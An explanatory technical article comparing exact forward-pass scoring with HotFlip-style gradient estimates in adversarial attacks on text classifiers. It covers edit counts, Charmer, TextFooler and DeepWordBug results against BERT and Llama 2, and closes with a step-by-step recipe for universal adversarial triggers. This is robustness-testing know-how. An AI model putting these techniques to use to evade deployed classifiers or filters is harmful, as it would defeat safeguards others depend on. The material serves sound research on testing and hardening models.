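# Forward-pass scoring and gradient estimates in adversarial attacks on text: exactness, cost and access

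## What it means to score a change to a text

An adversarial attack on text is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a model err. People run such attacks to test a model's robustness by finding out how small a change is enough. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which changing one character is enough. A classifier sorted news texts from the AG News collection into four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One text reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism", and the classifier labelled it World with a probability of 57%. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the classifier labelled the text Science/Technology with a probability of 95%.

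The capital P has nothing to do with technology, and it was one of thousands of possible one-character changes to the sentence. To find it, the attackers had to score each change, which means assigning it a number that measures how far it would push the classifier towards an error. The obvious method is to make each change in turn, run the model on the result and record the outcome. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead ran the model once on the original sentence, computed a gradient, and used it to predict the effect of every change.

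Their network was small and is now long out of date, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues attacked a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, using the same kind of news items. Their attacks succeeded 98.5% of the time and changed fewer than four characters on average. Attacks on classifiers built on Llama 2, a much larger model from 2023, succeeded more than 95% of the time.

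### From characters to a gradient

A token is the unit of text that a model reads. It can be a character, a word or a piece of a word. For a model that reads characters, the Soweto sentence is 98 tokens long, counting spaces and the full stop.

A one-hot vector represents the token at a given place in a text. It has one position for every token in the alphabet or vocabulary, with a 1 at the position of the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. If the alphabet has 70 symbols, the vector for the last letter of "mood" has a 1 at the position for "d" and 69 zeros. Changing the word to "mooP" moves the 1 to the position for "P".

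An embedding is the vector of numbers that represents a token in the model's later layers. The model stores these embeddings as the rows of a matrix, E, with one row for each token. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) writes the embeddings of a whole text as the product SE, where S is the stack of the text's one-hot vectors and each one selects its token's row of E. The HotFlip classifier used an embedding of 25 numbers for each character.

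The loss is the number the tester tries to raise or lower. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label, so it grows as the model becomes less sure of the right answer. The model first gave World 57% on the Soweto sentence, a loss of about 0.56. After the edit, it gave Sci/Tech 95%, which left at most 5% for World and a loss of at least 3.0.

A forward pass is one run of the model on an input, from the tokens through the embeddings and layers to the output and the loss. One forward pass on the original sentence gave the 57%, and another on the edited sentence gave the 95%. A loss measured by running the model on the changed text is an exact score.

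A backward pass follows a forward pass. It starts at the loss and works back through the layers to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus at each step to compute the gradient.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes slightly. The one-hot vectors of the Soweto sentence hold 98 × 70 = 6,860 numbers, so the gradient has 6,860 entries. One entry is for "P" at the end of "mood", even though "P" is not there and its input number is 0. A single backward pass therefore gives some information about every possible swap. HotFlip's formula uses the entries for the old and new characters to calculate a gradient estimate, which is a predicted change in loss.

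### Why nobody can try everything

Each permitted changed version of a text is a candidate. Write x for the original text, y for its true label, J for the loss and r for the largest number of edits the tester allows. The search problem is then

max J(x′, y) over all texts x′ that at most r permitted edits can produce from x.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong label lowers the loss on that label instead. Many attacks stop at the first candidate that the model gets wrong. A tester who wants to certify that no such candidate exists has a harder job, because any text left unchecked could be one the model gets wrong.

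Scoring every candidate is manageable when r = 1. Any of the 98 characters in the Soweto sentence can become any of the 69 other symbols, which makes 6,762 candidates. If insertions and deletions also count as edits, there are at most 13,987, by a bound from Abad Rocamora et al. (2024). Two swaps at different places give about 22.6 million candidates, and three give about 50 billion. At a thousand forward passes a second, the single swaps take seven seconds, the pairs more than six hours and the triples about a year and a half. HotFlip's limit was 10% of the characters in a text, which here allows nine swaps and gives more than 10²⁸ candidates.

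The number of candidate texts grows just as steeply under much tighter rules. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) allowed each character a single substitute, a neighbour on the keyboard. In the test set from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the sentence with the most candidates had 205 possible swaps. Counting the original sentence, that gives 206 texts with up to one swap, 21,116 with up to two, and more than 1.4 million with up to three. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher later allowed any character in the data, as well as insertions and deletions. They could check every candidate at one edit but ran out of time at two.

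| Permitted edits | Data | Up to 1 edit | Up to 2 edits | Up to 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for a word (Huang and colleagues) | SST | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| One keyboard neighbour per character (Huang and colleagues) | SST | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| One keyboard neighbour per character (Huang and colleagues) | AG News | 722 | 260,282 | not counted |
| Any swap, insertion or deletion (Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 2025) | SST | 33,742 | not counted | not counted |
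| Any swap, insertion or deletion (Abad Rocamora and colleagues, 2025) | AG News | 85,686 | not counted | not counted |

Some attacks set no limit on how many words may change. If each of W words has T substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 changed texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses this count to explain why attackers need search. Four synonyms for each of the sixteen words in the Soweto sentence make about 153 billion versions. For IMDB film reviews, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

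A practical attack therefore builds up its edits a few at a time, and each step involves choosing which of several hundred or several tens of thousands of single edits to keep. The choice between an exact score and a gradient estimate matters at this step. Running 49 forward passes to compare 49 synonyms is manageable, but with 85,686 candidates per step, a prediction from one gradient is much more attractive, provided it is accurate enough.

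### Why text is harder than images

Gradients were first used in adversarial attacks on images, where they fit the problem well because they describe the effect of small changes, which are what the attacker makes. OpenAI describes an example in which a small calculated disturbance makes a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, works in a single step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the method uses the gradient to determine whether each pixel's intensity should go up or down, then shifts all the pixels at once by the same small amount.

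A token cannot change by a small amount. For example, the last letter of "mood" cannot be 99% "d" and 1% "P". Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) faced this problem in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* when they adapted an image method to text. One-hot vectors allow no infinitesimal change, so they perturbed the embeddings instead. But a slightly perturbed embedding lies between the rows of the embedding matrix and corresponds to no word. They therefore proposed their method as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence against real attackers, who have to submit real text.

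An attacker can go back from the disturbed embedding to a real token. *SemAttack* (2022) adjusts the embeddings by gradient descent, then chooses the closest token from a set of permitted substitutes. This last step is still a jump, so the loss at the new token may differ from the gradient's estimate. Every gradient estimate for text carries this risk, because the gradient gives rates of change at the original text, and the edited text is some distance away.

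Text also lacks a good measure of how small a change is. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) and *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) both list this as a difficulty separate from the missing gradient steps. For images, a tester can cap the change in each pixel and be fairly confident that nobody will see the difference. In text, readers notice altered words, and a single deletion can reverse the meaning. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of deleting a negation, which changes the sentiment of a sentence. Counting edits does not solve the problem, because two replacements can have the same count even if one is close in meaning to the original word and the other is its opposite, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*.

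### Which edits, what score, what search

An attack involves three choices that are easy to confuse. The edit set defines which changes are allowed. The scoring rule assigns a number to each candidate. The search method determines which candidates to examine and which to build on.

The misspelling attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) separates the edit set, the scoring and the search. Within a word, the attacker can swap two neighbouring characters, drop one, replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard, or insert one. The scores are exact because the attacker runs the classifier on each candidate. The search is greedy. If no single edit changes the label, the attacker keeps the edit that left the classifier least confident and tries every permitted edit on the remaining words. Gradient estimates could replace the exact scores without changing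 the edit set or the search. HotFlip pairs gradient estimates with a beam search, which keeps the best few partial solutions at each step instead of only one. That search would also work with exact scores, but it would take more computation.

The literature often treats the scoring rule as part of another component of the attack. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library for testing language models, divides an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a transformation that generates changed texts, and a search method, with no separate component for scoring. It lists HotFlip's gradient under transformations, as a "gradient-based word swap", in the same column as swaps taken from a thesaurus, even though the gradient ranks candidates and a thesaurus only supplies them. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth,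 Gao and colleagues, 2021) calls the ranking step the scoring function and describes the exact loss and the gradient approximation as two versions of it.

Constraints are part of the definition of the edit set. Most of them exist to preserve meaning, because a changed label doesn't show that the model made an error if the correct label has changed too. Morris and colleagues give an example of an acceptable edit, in which replacing "perfect performance" with "spotless performance" moves a sentiment classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative. Ebrahimi and colleagues observe that changing "good" to "bad" in a film review would not be an attack, since the model should change its answer.

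For character changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues required only that the altered word not be another word in the vocabulary. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% on clean texts to 85.7% on altered ones. Swapping whole words needed stricter rules. The two words had to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and the attack could not change function words such as "the". Under these rules, HotFlip produced only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the SST test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. The character attack had succeeded on more than 90% of texts, but with a different classifier and different data. Jia and colleagues allowed each word at most eight substitutes, all close to it in a space of word vectors built to keep opposites apart. They also rejected any substitute that made the text much less probable under a language model.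 This filtering still left 10³¹ versions of a typical review.

### Access, queries and success

An attacker's access to the model limits which scoring rules the attacker can use. White-box access includes the model's parameters, and so its gradients. Black-box access includes only the outputs, which may be probabilities for each label or just the label. Each input the attacker sends to the model is a query. A black-box attacker who receives probabilities can compute exact scores with one query per candidate, but cannot run a backward pass.

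Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. This rate depends on all three choices, and the edit set can easily affect it more than the other two. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search, with the same exact scoring, against a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, and varied only the source of the substitute words and the constraints on them. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews when the substitutes were neighbours in a space of word vectors, 63.2% when they came from WordNet, a lexical database, and 93.2% when they came from HowNet, another such database. Replacing the greedy search with a beam search that kept eight partial solutions raised the 39.5% only to 42.7%, and took nearly seven times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues complain that new search methods often come with a new edit set, so readers cannot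 tell which of the two produced the improvement. A comparison of exact scores with gradient estimates can have the same problem unless both methods choose from the same candidates and use the same search.

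## Scoring every candidate with a forward pass

The most direct way to choose an edit is to try every permitted one. A tester runs the model on each one-edit version of the text and keeps the version with the highest loss. If the model still gives the right label, the tester repeats the process from that version until the model errs or the tester reaches the limit on edits.

These forward passes are independent, so a GPU can run hundreds of candidates in one batch. Batching saves time but doesn't reduce the number of passes.

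The tester also has to choose which number to compare. Yoo and colleagues used one minus the probability of the true label, which ranks candidates in the same order as the usual negative logarithm of that probability. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the true one. This loss has the advantage of a clear threshold, because the model errs once the loss rises above zero. With three or more labels, it can also rank candidates differently from the logarithmic loss. Suppose one edit leaves the true label at 45% and the wrong labels at 44% and 11%, while another leaves the true label at 40% and the wrong ones at 30% each. The second edit has the higher logarithmic loss, but the first has the higher Carlini-Wagner loss because it is much closer to causing an error.

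### Ranking the words first

For a text of W words with T substitutes each, one round of the full search takes W × T passes, and the search may need as many as W rounds. Most attacks use fewer passes. They first use about one pass per word to find which words most affect the model's output, then try substitutes only at those words, starting with the most influential. The number of passes then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square.

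An early attack of this kind is DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, designed for attackers who cannot see inside the model. Its basic importance score for a word is

F(original text) − F(text with that word replaced by "unknown"),

where F is the model's score for its prediction and "unknown" is the entry that word-based models use for any word outside their dictionary. DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-ranked words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting a letter at random. It does not test the misspellings. The forward passes determine where to edit, and chance determines what the edit is.

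This works better than one might expect because the classifiers of the time treated nearly all misspellings alike. In a word-based model with a 20,000-word dictionary, almost any typo turns a word into "unknown", so the ranking pass has already measured the effect of the edit. Newer models split an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in their dictionary. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran DeepWordBug against BERT classifiers, none of the altered sentences contained an unknown token. For these models, the importance score only roughly predicts the effect of a particular typo.

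Gao and colleagues also ranked words by the size of the gradient at each word. Against a character-based network, with at most 30 characters changed, ranking by forward passes cut accuracy by an average of 49% across eight datasets. Ranking by gradient size cut it by 22%, and choosing at random by 11%. The gradient ranking did better on one dataset, of spam emails. This comparison is weak evidence about HotFlip's method, which uses the gradient to predict the effect of a particular swap. Gradient size measures how sensitive the loss is to a word, but not whether a given replacement would raise or lower it. Results were mixed in Yoo and colleagues' tests on BERT with substitutes from HowNet, where ranking by gradient size did slightly better than ranking by deletion on short film reviews (56.6% success against 53.6%) but clearly worse on longer Yelp reviews (77.6% against 91.9%).

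*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which uses forward passes both to rank words and to choose their replacements. To rank the words, it deletes each one in turn and records how far the score of the true label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, it adds the rise in the new label's score. After removing function words such as "the" from the ranking, it takes the top word and collects up to 50 close synonyms. It discards those with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence too much according to a separate similarity model, then runs the classifier on the sentence with each remaining synonym. If any of them causes an error, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that leaves the classifier least confident and moves on to the next word.

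Against BERT, this took an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words, or between five and eight queries per word. Accuracy on the film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%.

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by choosing words at random instead. Accuracy on the film reviews then fell only to 68.3%, and they concluded that the ranking was crucial. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect. With WordNet synonyms on similar reviews, attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time in order of importance and 53.4% in random order. The results probably differ because Jin and colleagues fixed the share of changed words, while Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words, so even a random order would eventually reach the important ones. The ranking matters most when the tester wants few edits, but it requires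 more queries. The attack used 40 on average with deletion ranking and 24 with random order.

### Making the ranking cheaper

Querying the model once per word takes many queries on a long text, and several attacks try to use fewer. In *FastWordBug*, Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020) recorded the part of speech of the most important word in each of 200 sample texts. For a new text, their attack queries the model once per sentence to rank the sentences, then selects words by part of speech without further queries. Against a small convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, it made 232 calls to the model per text, compared with 608 for DeepWordBug, and left accuracy lower (13.0% against 34.0%). On the shorter AG News texts, the saving was smaller (62 calls against 93).

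*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) builds on an earlier method called BinarySelect. BinarySelect deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose deletion lowers the model's confidence more, and splits that half again until one word remains. For a 200-word text, this finds a word in about 16 queries instead of 200. But against DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, a successful attack on IMDB reviews took 484 queries with BinarySelect, compared with 425 with word-by-word ranking. BinarySelect can miss the best word, and its attacks changed 9% of the text instead of 7%, so the extra substitutions probably used up some of the queries it saved.

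Belde and colleagues' best method deletes whole sentences first, then tests individual words once the remaining piece is short enough. It needed 362 queries on the same task and succeeded 98% of the time, against 99% for word-by-word ranking. They report a saving of up to 25.82%, which they illustrate with the drop from BinarySelect's 484 queries, but the saving over word-by-word ranking is about 15%. Against Llama 3, a large language model from 2024, the sentence-level method needed 436 to 459 queries, depending on its settings, which is more than the 430 for word-by-word ranking. The best of their other variants needed 415. *SEP-Attack* (2026) still lists the large number of queries as an obstacle to using such attacks in practice.

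### Charmer, step by step

Word rankings are of limited use to an attacker who wants to change single characters, because they don't show which letter of a word to change and they leave out the gaps where a new character could go. Abad Rocamora and colleagues designed their character attack, Charmer, to rank every place where an edit could happen.

1. Expand the text by putting a marker before, between and after its characters. The word "mood" becomes "·m·o·o·d·", which has nine positions. Every single-character edit is now a replacement at one position. Replacing "d" with "P" gives "mooP", replacing the last marker with "y" gives "moody", and replacing "d" with a marker deletes it. The leftover markers then come out again.
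2. Put a test character, a space, at each position in turn and run the model on the result. If the position already holds a space, delete the space instead.
3. Keep the n positions where the test raised the loss most.
4. At each of these positions, try every character in the alphabet as well as the marker, and run the model on all the resulting texts as a batch.
5. Keep the text with the highest loss. If the model still labels it correctly, return to the first step with this text.

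Charmer ranks the positions again after every edit, because one edit can change which other positions matter. DeepWordBug and TextFooler rank them only once. The limit was 10 edits, or 20 for AG News, whose texts are longer.

Write |S| for the number of characters in the text and |Γ| for the number in the alphabet. Each edit then takes

(2|S| + 1) + n(|Γ| + 1)

forward passes, while trying every character at every position would take (2|S| + 1)(|Γ| + 1). Sentences in SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, have about 214 positions on average, and the alphabet for that dataset has 55 characters. With n = 20, Charmer needs 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 passes per edit, compared with 11,984 for the full search.

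The saving grows with the length of the text, because length affects only the first term of Charmer's formula. The longest AG News text has 844 characters and the dataset's alphabet has 82, so the full search takes 140,187 passes per edit and Charmer takes 3,349. Both formulas slightly overcount the distinct texts. For example, deleting either "o" from "mood" gives the same result, and replacing a character with itself changes nothing.

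To choose n, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried nine values from 1 to 70 on SST-2, allowing one edit. The success rate rose with n, but only slowly after 20. At every value, the ranked positions gave far better results than the same number of random ones. The ranking added about a quarter of a second per text.

Running a large language model thousands of times per edit takes a lot of compute, so for Llama 2 the attack sets n to 1 and adds a coarser ranking first. It masks each token of the input to find the ones that matter most, then tests character positions only within those tokens. The classifier is a prompt that asks whether a review is positive or negative, and the attack computes the loss from the probabilities of the possible answers. On SST-2, the extra ranking cut the time per text from 3.32 to 1.47 seconds and left the success rate almost unchanged, at about 95.5%. On QNLI, where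 the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the time fell from 10.30 to 5.66 seconds, but the success rate fell from 96.82% to 93.51%.

### How well it does

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with nine other attacks, running them all on the same type of graphics processor. The table gives their results against BERT classifiers for Charmer, its faster version with n = 1, and five of the other attacks. The misspelling attack is the greedy attack by Pruthi and colleagues described earlier. GBDA and TextGrad are white-box attacks that search with gradients.

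| Attack | What it edits | SST-2: success | SST-2: characters changed | SST-2: seconds | AG News: success | AG News: characters changed | AG News: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer (n = 20) | Characters | 100% | 1.47 | 1.27 | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |
| Charmer-Fast (n = 1) | Characters | 100% | 1.74 | 0.34 | 95.86% | 4.85 | 3.12 |
| Misspelling attack | Characters | 90.94% | 2.22 | 4.86 | 90.02% | 6.25 | 49.47 |
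| DeepWordBug | Characters | 81.39% | 3.74 | 0.22 | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.81 |
| TextFooler | Words | 95.16% | 17.17 | 0.90 | 78.98% | 53.18 | 3.75 |
| TextGrad | Tokens | 94.04% | 21.61 | 19.94 | 85.85% | 55.38 | 7.98 |
| GBDA | Tokens | 83.37% | 12.20 | 9.32 | 42.09% | 17.76 | 13.86 |

On SST-2, Charmer succeeded more often than the gradient attacks TextGrad and GBDA, and was many times faster. This doesn't show that forward passes work better than gradients, because the attacks were choosing from different edits. TextGrad and GBDA replace whole tokens. Given the review "it's a charming and often affecting journey", TextGrad produced "it's a dangerous and often affecting travelling", while Charmer changed "charming" to "%harming". Abad Rocamora and colleagues also cite a finding by TextGrad's developers that 56.5% of its attacks change the meaning of the sentence.

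Charmer's speed advantage over TextGrad is not general either. TextGrad's 19.94 seconds against BERT on SST-2 is unusually slow. It took 3.75 seconds on the same data against RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and was slightly faster than Charmer against BERT on AG News.

The misspelling attack also edits characters, but under tighter rules. It cannot change the first or last letter of a word, edit a word of fewer than four letters or change the same word twice, and it can replace a character only with one from a neighbouring key. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues imposed most of these rules on Charmer, its success rate on SST-2 fell from 100% to 96.65%, so the rules explain part of Charmer's lead over the misspelling attack, which succeeded 90.94% of the time. The misspelling attack is slower because it has no ranking step and searches through every permitted edit, which takes most of a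 minute on a long news text.

Charmer's designers built and then rejected a variant that allows a closer comparison between forward passes and gradients. It still picks positions with forward passes, but chooses among the candidates by projected gradient ascent. Each candidate gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The model runs on the weighted average of the candidates' embeddings, and the attack repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the loss, bringing their total back to 1 each time. At the end, it takes the candidate with the largest weight.

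With the same kinds of edit and the same way of choosing positions, the gradient version did worse on nearly every measure except time. On AG News it succeeded 86.94% of the time instead of 98.51%, and saved only about half a second. On SST-2 it succeeded 97.52% of the time and changed 2.68 characters on average instead of 1.47. The largest gap was on RTE, a small set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second follows from the first. The gradient version cut the time on RTE from 2.50 to 0.65 seconds, but success fell from 97.01% to 72.64%.

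One weakness of this approach is that the weights can settle on a blend of embeddings that has a high loss even though no single candidate in it does. HotFlip never evaluates such a blend, so these results do not measure the accuracy of its single-gradient estimate. They do suggest that scoring every candidate with a forward pass is hard to improve on when a batch of about a thousand candidates fits on the processor.

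### What "exact" covers

Here, "exact" means only that the score is the loss of one particular text on one particular model, with no approximation error. If the score shows that the model errs on that text, the attack has succeeded and nothing remains to check.

The exactness of a forward-pass score does not extend to other models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues took the altered texts that Charmer and TextFooler had found against one classifier and tested them on another trained on the same task. The highest success rate was 55.48%, and on AG News the rate never exceeded 9.77%.

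Exact scores for individual edits do not show which combination of edits is best. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a confident positive label. Changing either word alone barely affects the loss, so both edits correctly get low scores. Changing both might reverse the label, but a search that keeps only the best single edit at each step may never try that combination. Deletion ranking has the same problem, since deleting either word alone makes little difference.

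Yoo and colleagues' results give an idea of how much this matters. They attacked a BERT classifier of short film reviews using HowNet substitutes and exact scores throughout, and changed only the search:

| Search | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking, then substitutes word by word | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy search over all words | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search keeping eight partial solutions | 81.2% | 632 |

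Most of the gain came from considering every word at each step. Keeping several partial solutions tripled the number of queries but added little. A tester who used only the search that needed the fewest queries would have judged this classifier much more robust than it was.

Charmer's ranking can discard good edits too. It ranks each position by the effect of putting a space there, but a dollar sign might work where a space does not. Reducing n from 20 to 1 did not change the success rate on SST-2, but lowered it from 97.01% to 89.55% on RTE. Charmer-Fast scored its remaining candidates exactly, but failed more often on RTE because it never ran the model on the candidates that the ranking had discarded.

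Forward-pass scores are also exact only for the model's response, and don't show whether an edit changed the right answer. Jin and colleagues asked people to label a mixture of original and altered sentences. The labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset similar to RTE. In some of the remaining cases, the right answer may have changed. In one of their examples, "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a sentence about a kid.

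Ranking candidates by a single forward pass assumes that the model gives the same output each time it reads the same text. Some models do not, for instance when dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, stays on at run time. The loss then varies from pass to pass, and the highest-scoring candidate among a thousand may have come first by chance. The tester can run the leading candidates several times and compare their average losses, though this requires more passes.

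## Estimating the effect of a change from one gradient

Charmer runs the model more than a thousand times to choose one edit to a short film review, while HotFlip uses one forward and one backward pass. HotFlip uses the gradient to predict the effect of an edit. Close to any point, a smooth function is almost a straight line, so multiplying its slope by the size of a small step gives roughly the change in its value.

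### From a slope to a score

Join the one-hot vectors of a text into one long vector, x. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the word "flip" for replacing character a with character b at place i, and write it as a vector v with −1 at a's position in place i, +1 at b's position in the same place, and 0 everywhere else. The changed text is x + v, and the first-order Taylor approximation of its loss is

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v,

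where ∇J(x) is the gradient at the original text. The dot product multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Only two entries of v are not zero, so

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x_i(b) − ∂J/∂x_i(a).

The first term is the gradient entry for the new character, and the second is the entry for the character already there. A high entry for "P" doesn't help the attacker if the entry for "d" is higher, because the swap removes the "d" as well as adding the "P". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) present the same formula in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* as an approximation to the true difference between the two losses.

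The approximation leaves out the second-order and higher terms of the Taylor series. The vector v has length √2 whichever characters are involved, so these terms can be large.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, use a second form of the estimate, which works with embeddings instead of one-hot vectors. Write E_c for the row of the embedding matrix that belongs to token c, and g_i for the gradient with respect to the embedding at place i. The one-hot entry for c multiplies the row E_c, so by the chain rule

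∂J/∂x_i(c) = E_c · g_i

for every token c. Putting this into the difference of the two derivatives gives

estimated change in loss = (E_b − E_a) · g_i,

or the new embedding minus the old one, dotted with the embedding gradient. The two forms are exactly equal because the step from one-hot vectors to embeddings is itself linear.

For example, suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for "d" and (0, 2) for "P", and the embedding gradient at that place is (−0.5, 0.6). The one-hot gradient entries are then −0.5 for "d" and 1.2 for "P", and their difference is 1.7. The embedding form gives the same value, (−1, 2) · (−0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7.

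Multiplying the matrix E by g_i gives the entries for the whole vocabulary at one place. Stacking the gradients g_i as the rows of a matrix G and computing GEᵀ covers every place. For the Soweto sentence, G has 98 rows of 25 numbers and Eᵀ has 25 rows of 70, so the product has 6,860 entries. Subtracting from each row the entry for the character already there leaves 98 zeros, for the characters that stay the same, and 6,762 estimates, one for each possible swap. The subtraction matters only when the attacker compares swaps at different places, since all replacements at a single place lose the same amount. Wallace and colleagues note that this calculation is easy to run in parallel and took less computation than a forward pass for every model they attacked.

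### Insertions and deletions

The formula covers swaps, but an attacker may also insert or delete characters. HotFlip's classifier gives each word a fixed number of places and fills the unused ones at the end with padding. An insertion or deletion shifts the later letters of the word, and Ebrahimi and colleagues treat this shift as a series of swaps. Inserting a "T" to turn "you" into "yoTu" takes two swaps, because "u" becomes "T" and the padding after it becomes "u". Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five, because the other four letters each move one place to the left and padding replaces the last "s".

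The estimate for the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips, all from the same gradient. The vector for a chain of N flips has N entries of −1 and N of +1, so its length is √(2N). This is 2 for "yoTu" and about 3.2 for "hips", compared with about 1.4 for a single flip. A long chain can have a large sum just because it has more terms, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each sum by √(2N). This makes the three kinds of edit comparable, but the result is the predicted change in loss per unit of distance, not the total predicted change. The order of single flips stays the same because they are all divided by √2.

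Estimates are probably less reliable for insertions and deletions than for swaps. The classifier's convolutional filters slide along each word and detect short runs of letters, and "ships" and "hips" share most of these runs. The chain still counts the deletion as five separate replacements, one for each position in the word. In a model that reads the text as one unbroken sequence, the chain would continue to the end of the text instead of the end of the word.

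### Adding up several edits

A gradient gives estimates only for changes to the text used to compute it, so HotFlip computes a new gradient after each edit. Its beam search starts with the b edits that have the highest estimates, applies each to its own copy of the text, and runs a forward and a backward pass on each copy. The new gradients give estimates for the second edit, and the search keeps the b best pairs of edits. It repeats this process until it reaches the limit on edits.

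Call the original text x₀ and the texts after one and two edits x₁ and x₂. The score of a sequence of three edits is

estimate for edit 1 at x₀ + estimate for edit 2 at x₁ + estimate for edit 3 at x₂.

The true change in loss also splits into three parts:

[J(x₁) − J(x₀)] + [J(x₂) − J(x₁)] + [J(x₃) − J(x₂)].

Each estimate approximates one of these brackets, so the running score is a sum of estimates, not a measured loss. The errors of the steps add up, though some may cancel. The search could avoid part of this error without extra passes through the model. Each backward pass follows a forward pass, so the attacker already knows J(x₁) and J(x₂) when choosing the third edit, but HotFlip's score does not use them.

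Computing a new gradient helps when one edit changes the effect of another, as in the review that called a film both "superb" and "wonderful". Once the attacker has changed "superb", a new gradient can show that the positive label now depends on "wonderful". But the attacker has to make the first edit before a gradient can show this, and Madsen and colleagues criticise HotFlip for missing combined effects, such as a double negative.

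### How well HotFlip's attacks worked

Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018) attacked a CharCNN-LSTM classifier, in which convolutional filters turn the characters of each word into a vector and a recurrent network (an LSTM) reads these vectors in order. They trained the classifier on 120,000 AG News texts and attacked a tenth of the 7,600 test texts, using a beam of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters.

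An attack counted as a success only if the classifier gave the wrong label with confidence at or above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, the beam search still succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. A greedy search did worse, especially at high thresholds. With the threshold at 0.5, the beam search changed an average of 4.18% of the characters, or about four in a text as long as the Soweto sentence. Around 80% of the edits were flips, and among the rest, deletions were twice as common as insertions.

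These results show that the estimates were good enough to find successful attacks, but not that they were accurate. A beam search with thousands of candidates at each step can succeed even if many estimates are wrong, as long as some of the highest-ranked edits raise the loss.

So few characters were enough partly because an edit that looks small to a reader can greatly change the vector that the classifier's character layers produce for a word. Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral" and searched for the words with the most similar vectors. The closest words included "moral" and "coral", but "local" was not among the top five.

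The same formula works for whole words, with one-hot vectors over a vocabulary instead of an alphabet. HotFlip's word attack produced only the 41 successes mentioned earlier, probably more because of its strict rules than because of the estimate. A new word's embedding had to have a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with the old one's, which excludes most of the vocabulary. In one of the odder successes, the attack changed the label of a very negative review by replacing "good" with "terrific".

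### One trigger for every text

HotFlip has to search again for each new text. Wallace and colleagues adapted its estimate to look for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that causes errors when placed in front of any text in a dataset. Once an attacker has found a trigger, they can use it without further access to the model and share it with others. A tester can use it to find weaknesses that affect a whole dataset.

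The attacker picks a wrong label and searches for the trigger that gives it the lowest average loss:

1. Start with a filler such as "the the the" and put it in front of every text in a batch.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on the batch, and average the embedding gradients at each place in the trigger.
3. At each place, compute (E_b − E_a) · g for every token b in the vocabulary, where g is the average gradient. Keep the k tokens with the lowest values, because the aim is to lower the loss on the wrong label.
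4. Go through the trigger from left to right. At each place, try the k tokens, run the model on the batch with each resulting trigger, and keep the triggers with the lowest measured loss.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

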